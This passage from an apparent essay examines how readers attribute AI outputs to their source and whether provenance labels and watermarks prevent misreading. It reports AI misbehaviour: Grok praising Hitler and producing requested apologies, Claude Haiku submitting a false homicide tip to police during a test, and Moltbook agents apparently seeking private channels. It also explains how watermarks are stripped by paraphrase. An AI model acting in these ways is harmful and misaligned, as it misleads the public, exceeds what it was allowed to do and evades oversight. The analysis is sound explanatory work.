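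Researchers could test for a change in meaning more directly by showing GPT-4o, before fine-tuning, both versions of each example and asking what the assistant is doing in its reply. If GPT-4o described sabotage in one version and teaching in the other, they could check whether the examples with the clearest difference also cause the most harm in fine-tuning. They would need to compare examples whose replies were equally unlikely before fine-tuning, because otherwise the simpler explanation would predict the same result.

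## Disputed outputs and who was taken to be speaking

In several public disputes since 2022, people read an AI output one way, then learned something about its source that called for a different reading. These cases show that the problem occurs outside experiments, but not how common it is, because journalists report the outputs that cause trouble and nobody counts the ones that readers attribute correctly. They also can't isolate the effect of a source label, because the public usually learned the source along with other things, such as a company's excuse or a critic's argument.

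### Three explanations for Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X from its own account. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes one exchange under a post by the founder of Gab, a network popular with extremists. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem", referring to Jewish people, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question."

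Within days, Musk and xAI had given three explanations, and each put the cause in a different place.

| Who and when | Explanation | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 9 July | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Users |
| xAI, 12 July | A faulty update had changed how Grok behaved | The deployer's instructions |
| Musk, 12 July | "Too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" | Training |

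The first explanation has some support, since neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. xAI then blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and that it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

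This explanation and Musk's post about "garbage", which Maginative reproduces, could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. An instruction to match a thread's tone produces praise for Hitler only in a model that doesn't refuse to write it.

If xAI is right, Grok's answer was closer to an echo of the thread than to a considered reply. The sentence still praises Hitler, and people were right to object to it, but xAI's explanation changes what a reader can infer from it. An echo is evidence about the thread and a bad instruction, while an unprompted opinion would be evidence of a lasting tendency in the model. Outsiders could do little to check which it was. xAI was launching a new version of Grok that same week, so it had a reason to prefer the explanation that let it fix the problem by deleting some text.

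xAI's published system prompts provide some independent evidence. Neumann and colleagues reproduce several of that week's edits in *Who Controls the Conversation?* On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar permission in different words. On 15 July it added that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The edits confirm that xAI thought its instructions mattered, but not that any one line caused the posts.

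Even specialists can mix up such explanations. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed the July posts on "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt, but in its July statement xAI blamed its own update. The company had cited an unauthorized modification two months earlier, after a different set of Grok posts.

### What users know about system prompts

Readers can attribute an output to the deployer's instructions only if they know such instructions exist. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking users and found that 11.9 per cent were unaware of system prompts, 43.1 per cent knew about them and 45 per cent had suspected something like them. "Suspected" is an easy answer to give in a survey about system prompts, so the share who had really thought about them may be smaller. The participants were also fairly experienced, with nearly four in five using AI at least several times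 a week.

Users who know about system prompts may not recognize their effects. The survey didn't test whether users attribute to the model behaviour that a deployer chose, the mistake that Neumann and colleagues warn about. Some comments suggest that people can connect a chatbot's behaviour to its system prompt. One participant wrote that when a chatbot refuses an innocent request, "I get curious about the system prompt limiting the AI". Another worried that users might mistake answers shaped by a company's instructions for objective ones.

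A direct test would be to show people an airline's chatbot refusing to discuss the weather and ask them why it refused, without first mentioning system prompts. The refusal would come from a line in the prompt for some participants and from the model's training for others. If both groups gave the same explanations, people would be guessing.

Of the participants, 67.9 per cent wanted to see system prompts and another 21.1 per cent said it depended on the situation. The most popular format was the complete text (27 per cent), followed by a summary (22.8 per cent). Neumann and colleagues caution that models don't always follow their system prompts, so reading a prompt may not show how it affected the output. Someone who reads the airline's rule about weather could blame it for a refusal the model would have given anyway.

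### An apology and a non-apology on request

The same Grok account produced a clearer case at the turn of 2026. After Grok generated and shared a sexualized image of two young girls on 28 December, the account posted a message that began "I deeply regret an incident", called the image "a failure in safeguards" and ended "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

Many news organizations reported Grok's output as an admission. In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, the journalist Parker Molloy cites a Newsweek headline that described Grok as apologizing and a CNBC report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. User Mag quotes a Reuters headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images".

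In fact, a user had asked Grok for an apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s "apology"* (2026) reported that xAI had not posted the message and had been silent for days. The account then posted a second message, which read, "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal," and "It's just pixels." Orland (2026) pointed out in *No, Grok can’t really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* that this was also a reply to a user, who had asked for a defiant non-apology.

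An apology can be sincere even when someone requests it, and a child whose father tells her to say sorry may well mean it. The second message is better evidence than the request, because it shows that Grok would express regret or contempt for the same act depending on what somebody ordered. Neither text was a good guide to any settled attitude Grok may have.

The meaning changed here even by a strict standard. Readers first took the message as an apology and an announcement, and then had reason to take it as wording somebody had requested, like the colleague's line about the migration. The sentence about xAI's review matters most. If the company was speaking, the public could take it as notice that a review was under way. Corporate apologies usually include such a sentence, so in a text written on request it is almost no evidence of a review. The details about the image may still have been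 accurate, but a reader would have to confirm them elsewhere.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) goes further and argues that Grok cannot apologize at all because it has no sense of what is happening. That argument depends on whether a model can assert anything, which is unsettled. The objection to the headlines holds either way, because they would have been misleading even if Grok were capable of remorse.

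Readers could sometimes find the source. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions in its second paragraph that a user had asked for the apology. Anyone who read only the headline would not have known this, and even those who read on might not have seen why it mattered.

The account's history also made the mistake easier. xAI used Grok's account to apologize for the July posts, writing "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) credited that apology to the chatbot, although it came from the company. Official statements and text that any user could request appeared under the same account name. To tell them apart, a reader had to notice the word "we" or look for a user's request further up the thread.

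### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum meant only for posts by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. The agents appeared to found a religion, declare their hostility to humanity and look for ways to talk in private. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post that, according to Complex, claimed the bots were organizing a platform humans couldn't read.

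An agent's name on a Moltbook post did not reliably show who wrote it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that a hacker posed as Grok's account there. Peter Girnus later said he had spent 20 minutes writing the manifesto Karpathy shared. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and a person who boasts of a hoax has reasons to exaggerate.

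Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and found that two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that had never existed. The same call for a private channel can have a different purpose depending on who wrote it. Agents who write one may be planning to escape human oversight, but a messaging app seller who writes one under an agent's name is advertising.

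Li tried to measure how much of Moltbook was like this. Agents on the site wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so a post that an agent makes by itself should follow the last one at a regular interval. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

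Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were in the first group and 54.8 per cent in the second. None of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

Timing is indirect evidence of who chose the words, though. An owner may have told an agent to post right away and left the subject to the agent. Gaps between posts can also have other causes, such as the roughly 44 hours Moltbook was offline in early February. If an agent had 21 gaps, one of 44 hours and the rest of exactly four, its CoV would be about 1.4, and it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the outage.

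Li used the outage as a check. Owners had to log their agents back in by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but those owners didn't necessarily write the posts. Li also looked for wording that might indicate human involvement, such as promotional phrases, and found no association with timing. Li concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of influence, but the result could equally mean that one of them detects little influence of any kind.

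A regular schedule doesn't rule out human influence either, because owners write the prompts that determine how their agents behave. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". An owner who asked for a rebellious robot could get rebellious posts every four hours without further input. Some agents probably did write their posts with only loose guidance, though, so dismissing every post as a hoax would also be a misreading. Musk and Karpathy were wrong to treat the site as a single kind of source.

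### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, police in Philadelphia could have mistaken an AI model for a witness, the reverse of the error on Moltbook, where readers mistook people for machines. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of these pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

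Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text of the tip, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The writer recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a suspect, and the model had left the contact fields empty.

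Nobody investigated the tip. Police learned about it from Anthropic on 7 October and then found it listed as spam in the site's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Whoever or whatever classified it made the right decision without knowing the source. The message gave some grounds for that decision, since every detail in it was already on the page. But a frightened witness might also write vaguely and leave out a name, so the text alone couldn't prove that no witness existed.

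Once the source was known, Anthropic and the police interpreted the tip differently. Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have been "producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it added that its view might change. The police objected that an AI had passed off invented details as the word of somebody who knew about a killing. News reports favored one interpretation or the other through their choice of verb. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, which Officer republished as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), carries a summary in which the model "posed as" someone with knowledge of the case, which implies the deception that Anthropic doubts.

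Both readings can be correct, because Anthropic was describing what the model was trying to do and the police were describing what a detective would have understood. Grice would say that a sample text means nothing as a tip if nobody intended the police to believe it. But a police form has no way to mark a text as a sample, so everything submitted through it looks like a report. In the migration example, the colleague makes the requested line her own statement by sending it out, whereas here no person read the text before the model sent it.

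Anthropic's interpretation also deserves some caution because the company was explaining its own product. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", which treats the fault more as an action than as a falsehood. The dispute about intentions would have made no difference to a detective, because on either account nobody had seen anything near that street.

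### How courts attributed a chatbot's words

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a disputed output, and they have had to say how an ordinary person would understand it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

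Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one page was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

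*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) reached the opposite result. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit from a link. In ChatGPT's summary, the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group, but Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

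The court therefore treated the warnings as part of what the output meant to its reader. But it also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor recoverable damages, so OpenAI would have won even if the court had thought Riehl should take the summary literally. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to readers who know less about the lawsuit than Riehl, who had seen material that contradicted the summary.

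Grok falsely claimed in a public reply that the campaigning organization Campact, which is funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over the reply. The court treated it as a factual claim that xAI had made its own by publishing it on Grok's account.

The rulings differ partly because a defamation claim like Walters's requires fault, while a German court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding that it was careless. The readers' situations also differed. Riehl was the only reader, and the chatbot had just warned him, while anyone on X could come across Grok's claim about Campact with no warning attached. None of the three decisions settles the matter for other courts, because one came from a small-claims tribunal, another came from a trial court, and the Hamburg order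 was preliminary.

A court's answer about who was speaking can also differ from the one a reader needs. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, xAI might have been responsible for the January message that it was "reviewing to prevent future issues", since it appeared on the same account. But a reader who wanted to know whether a review was taking place would still have had to treat the message as something a user had requested.

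## Whether provenance labels prevent misreading

A note reading "written at a user's request" above Grok's January apology would probably have prevented some of the headlines that treated it as an admission. But a label can prevent a misreading only if somebody applies it, it is true, and it survives copying. Readers must then notice it, understand it and interpret the output more accurately because of it. There is useful recent evidence on the earlier conditions, much of it about images, but very little on whether labels improve readers' interpretations.

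### How the marks work

Many labels now depend on marks that software can read. One kind is a signed record attached to a file, usually in a format called C2PA, after the industry coalition that maintains it. The program that makes the file writes down what it did, computes a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs both, so that anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file still matches it. Adobe says its records may include the application, the AI model, the time, and whether the model generated the content or only modified it. Anthropic's records show only that Claude made or processed the file.

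A provenance record can have a valid signature and still be incomplete. Ordinary editing software can sign a new record that leaves out the AI step, so an image can carry a valid record describing it as human work while a watermark in its pixels marks it as AI-made. Only someone who checks both will see the conflict. A screenshot removes the record altogether, since it creates a new file from what is on the screen.

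Text pasted into a message has no file to hold a record, so companies use watermarks instead. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers can't see any difference, but somebody with the key can check how often the words match the choices it would produce. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes the result as a statistical pattern that is very unlikely to arise otherwise.

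In a simplified version, a passage contains *n* free choices between two equally good words, and the model always takes the one the key selects. Text written without the key agrees with each selection half the time by luck, so the chance that it agrees with all of them is:

*P*(full agreement by luck) = (1/2)ⁿ

Unmarked text would agree on all 20 choices about one time in a million. If an editor's changes leave only 15 in agreement, unmarked text would agree on at least that many about 2 per cent of the time. The migration sentence might contain three free choices, and one unmarked sentence in eight would agree on all three. Anthropic adds that factual passages hold less of the watermark, since only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The method is therefore weakest on short statements of fact, which the engineer most needs to trace.

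A thorough paraphrase removes a watermark because it replaces both the chosen words and the preceding words that determined the choice. Copying the text leaves the watermark intact, as does transcribing the words exactly from a screenshot.

AI agents can also sign the messages they send each other. Suppose one agent runs the tests and signs the message "All 212 checks passed on copy B at 14:05", and a second agent forwards it to the engineer with a summary. The engineer can confirm which agent reported the result and that nobody has altered the report. The message needs the time and the name of the copy, because otherwise an attacker could resend a genuine "all checks passed" from last week. But an agent will also sign a claim it picked up from a web page where someone planted it.

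| Mark | What a successful check shows | After copy and paste | After a screenshot | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Who signed the record, and that the file still matches it | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Text watermark | One company's model probably processed the words | Kept | Kept in the words | Usually lost |
| Signed agent message | The holder of a key signed exactly this text | Lost, unless the signature is copied too | Lost | Lost |

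### Who has to apply a label

Several governments now require marks or labels on AI-made content. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make the output detectable by software. It also requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to visibly label deepfakes and some published text.

| Rules | Start date | Do they cover text? | What the hidden mark must record |
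|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | That AI made or altered the content |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | That AI made it, the provider, and a content number |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and an identifier |

The European start date has an exception for systems already on the market, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments to the Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. California's date also comes from an amendment, which gives large online platforms their own duties from January 2027. In China, a user can ask for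 a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of supplying it.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the mandatory law behind it. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that this is roughly 150 words.

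The migration sentence has ten words. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) would exempt it in other forms too. Source code needs no mark, even if it includes comments in ordinary language, so the sentence could appear unmarked at the top of the migration script. Messages that only machines read are also exempt. A company's internal messages don't count as published, so the rule on visible labels doesn't apply to them. Even the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't cover coding assistants available only to professional developers, who are expected to know that already. These exemptions make sense in a law meant to protect the public from deception, but they leave any labelling in the engineer's case up to her employer.

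The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July 2026, but they will apply only once it formally adopts them in every EU language. Courts could interpret Article 50 differently from the guidelines.

For text on matters of public interest, deployers can omit the visible label if a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label, while a text that Claude only proofread gets a mark.

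That exemption is easier to defend than it looks, because an editor who checks an article and takes responsibility for it makes its claims the newspaper's own, much as the colleague makes the line about the migration her own by sending it out. But the exemption is hard to enforce. Freshfields notes that publishers must document their review procedures but needn't record each review, so an outsider can't easily tell whether anyone checked a particular article.

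### What a missing label shows

Suppose 40 of 100 texts are AI-made and 12 of those 40 carry a label. Of the 88 texts without a label, 28 are AI-made, or about 32 per cent. The share among all 100 texts is 40 per cent, so a missing label is only weak evidence of a human author.

If *p* is the share of texts that are AI-made, *c* is the share of those with a label, and no human text has one, then:

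*P*(AI-made | no label) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If 40 per cent of texts are AI-made, labelling two thirds of them would reduce the AI-made share of unlabelled texts to about 18 per cent, and labelling 90 per cent of them would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

Readers may assume that a human wrote an AI-written message. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave Americans messages about an assault weapons ban and asked who had probably written them. Of those who read an AI-written message, 94.4 per cent chose an answer other than "an artificial intelligence program", as did 94.7 per cent of those who read a human-written one. This suggests that readers couldn't tell the difference.

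But Bai and colleagues collected their data in late 2022, when few people had tried a chatbot, and they used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Only one of the seven answers they offered was an AI. By 2024, 31 per cent of the people who saw no label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought an AI had written the message. The assumption that a human wrote it had weakened, though most readers still didn't suspect an AI.

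Labels could strengthen the assumption of human authorship again. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, warned the drafters of the EU code that people might take a missing label as a sign that a human wrote the text. Suppose that 40 of 100 texts are AI-made, and that adversaries produce 4 of those and never label them. If everyone else labelled their AI-made texts, 64 texts would have no label, and 60 of those would be human. Readers who assumed that an unlabelled text had a human author would be right 94 per cent of the time, but the 4 texts they misjudged would all come from adversaries.

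### Whether the label is true

A genuine mark can still give the wrong impression. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI mark if they use Claude to clean up or translate them. Two days later, Anthropic explained that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word.

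The Commission's guidelines count translation as minor editing that needs no mark. If a person wrote a press release in German and Claude translated it into English, the translation would carry a watermark the law doesn't require, and a reader who took the watermark to mean "AI wrote this" would be wrong about where the claims came from. An adversary could also write a false test report and have Claude translate it to get a genuine watermark.

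Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a detected mark doesn't confirm a text's full provenance. It also says that six older models may not reliably mark their text if somebody changes the settings that control how words are chosen. A business that builds a product on one of these models could accidentally weaken the watermark.

Detectors also make mistakes, and a flag is less reliable when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-made texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If 40 of every 100 texts are AI-made, about 98 per cent of the flagged texts are AI-made. If only 2 in 100 are, the figure drops to 65 per cent, and about a third of the people whose work is flagged wrote it themselves.

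Readers can seldom tell when a label is false. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, false labels swayed people almost as much as true ones. China's rules let platforms express some doubt. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated content if the platform only detects traces. Three labels convey the platform's uncertainty more accurately than one would, though readers might not treat them differently.

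### Whether the label survives sharing

The best evidence on whether provenance labels survive on social media comes from two audits by the publication Indicator. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67 per cent. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok labelled about a third, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

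These figures reflect more than whether marks survive, because some files may never have had a C2PA record. Meta's tool didn't seem to attach one and instead used an older tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. The IPTC found that Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-made but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and concluded that those three weren't reading the tag. The device used for uploading also affected the result.

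The current figures may be better, since every platform except Instagram had improved since October and both audits took place before the European and Californian duties began. But David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results show why nobody should take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

Signatories to the EU code, as IPTC (2026) quotes it, promise not to intentionally remove existing marks when their AI systems transform someone's content, as far as is technically feasible. The Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. With text, a watermark survives being pasted into a post, but the platform can't turn it into a visible label unless it can run the detector of the company that added the watermark.

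### Whether readers notice and understand it

Even a visible label is easy to miss. In the nutrition experiment by König and colleagues, only about a third of the people shown the note took in that the source was an AI. If a platform labelled 67 per cent of AI-made posts and readers took in the label at that rate, they would learn the source of less than a quarter of those posts from the labels. This estimate combines results for pictures and text, so it only illustrates how losses add up.

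The European Commission tested its icons for AI content on users before releasing them. People recognized the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared with it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. AlgoSoc cautions that people may ignore notices that are too subtle or too frequent, so adding more labels may not help.

Readers can't detect a watermark without a detector. Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, although anyone can check a file for its C2PA record. Signatories to the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, someone tracing a paragraph may have to try one company's detector after another.

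A reader who notices a label may still misunderstand it. An early draft of the code would have required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" content from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped that requirement, although two of the optional icons still mark the difference. A general AI label could now mean that a model generated the whole text or that it rewrote a few paragraphs. Extra detail can also mislead. One participant in the study by Nakano and colleagues saw a division of labour in sentences that had been highlighted at random.

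### Whether it corrects the interpretation

People can heed a warning and still be influenced by the text. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the conversation more manipulative, but the chatbot still persuaded them half as much as it persuaded those who hadn't read them. This doesn't necessarily mean the warning failed, because a good argument is still good after the reader learns who wanted it made. To test whether such a warning protects people, researchers would have to include false claims and see whether readers stop believing those in particular.

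A true label can also cause a misreading. Readers were more likely to take "You ate so healthily!" for a misunderstanding when they thought an AI had written it, although a current chatbot would probably have written it as a joke. An accurate "AI-generated" label on such a reply would have pushed readers towards the wrong interpretation.

The label "AI-generated" has the same problem when applied to the migration sentence. It is true whether a model summarized a completed test, a colleague told the model to write the sentence, or the model copied it from an attacker's page. The engineer might suspect an error in the first case, when there is none, and overlook her colleague's request in the second. She learns only that a model was involved, which she probably knew, so the label doesn't help her tell which of the three happened.

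### A fuller label for the migration sentence

A reader needs to know which model wrote the sentence, who instructed it, whether somebody requested the wording, and who passed it on. European law mostly doesn't address these questions. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking focuses on how content came into being, "not on who created the content", and providers don't have to keep a full history. IPTC reports that the code encourages but does not require signatories to add more detailed information about origin to signed records.

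There are good reasons for this restraint. A watermark that identified users could expose a whistleblower who had asked a chatbot to polish a complaint. Inside a company, where colleagues already sign their messages, a label can reveal more. One for the migration sentence might read:

> The release assistant (model version 4.2) wrote this line at 14:10 on 3 December after a member of the communications team asked for "one line saying the migration is tested and safe". The assistant did not open a test log. The release manager forwarded the line at 15:32 without checking it.

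With this label, the engineer would be unlikely to mistake the sentence for a test report by the assistant, but she could wrongly doubt the claim. The colleague may have read the log herself and asked for accurate wording. If so, "did not open a test log" is true but makes a sound claim look baseless. The request is also ambiguous, because "saying the migration is tested" could describe a known fact or a hope.

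The label also omits the system prompt and the model's training, either of which could have shaped the wording. If the assistant had read ten web pages first, a log could show which ones it opened but not which, if any, supplied the claim. Asking the model wouldn't be a reliable way to find out, since the models Zhou and colleagues tested often failed to report what had influenced them.

The details therefore have to come from whoever can vouch for them. The provider can sign the model version, and the company's software can record the request and the tools the assistant used. The label can include the release manager's step only if the message stays inside that software. Without a signature, an attacker could forge the whole label, including the time and a job title. If somebody copies only the sentence into a chat, the engineer sees it without the label.

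The label is also 50 words long, for a sentence of ten. Many people would skip it, so a company might display "Requested wording, no test log attached" and put the rest behind a link. This hides most of the history to prevent the one mistake that is both likely and serious. A company more worried about planted text would display a different line, such as "Based on an outside web page".

### The case for labels and the case against relying on them

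Defenders of labels can point out that most AI-made text doesn't come from adversaries. The colleague who asked for a line about the migration has no reason to hide the request, and a label would save her from being misunderstood. Labels also appear to reduce persuasiveness only slightly, since Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop when an accurate message carried an AI label. Nor does every reader have to check for the mark, because a fact-checker with a detector can warn thousands of people who would never run one.

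Different marks can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU code combines several techniques because no single one meets all the legal requirements for marking. A watermark can survive after a C2PA record is lost, but the signed record can hold details that a watermark can't.

Labels are least reliable when somebody wants to deceive, because that person can choose a tool that adds no mark, paraphrase the text, or take a screenshot. Watermarks also depend on the model's operator, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. When honest authors become known for labelling AI text, readers may trust unlabelled text more, which helps dishonest authors. Better labelling by honest companies doesn't solve this, as the example with four hostile texts showed.

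A label is most useful when one organization controls the model, the log and the screen on which the message appears. The engineer's company could automatically label every requested status line and link every genuine test report to its log. If 40 per cent of its status lines were requested wording and the software labelled 99 per cent of those, less than 1 per cent of unlabelled lines would be requested wording, so a missing label would be strong evidence that nobody had requested the wording. The engineer would still have to open the log to find evidence that the migration was safe.
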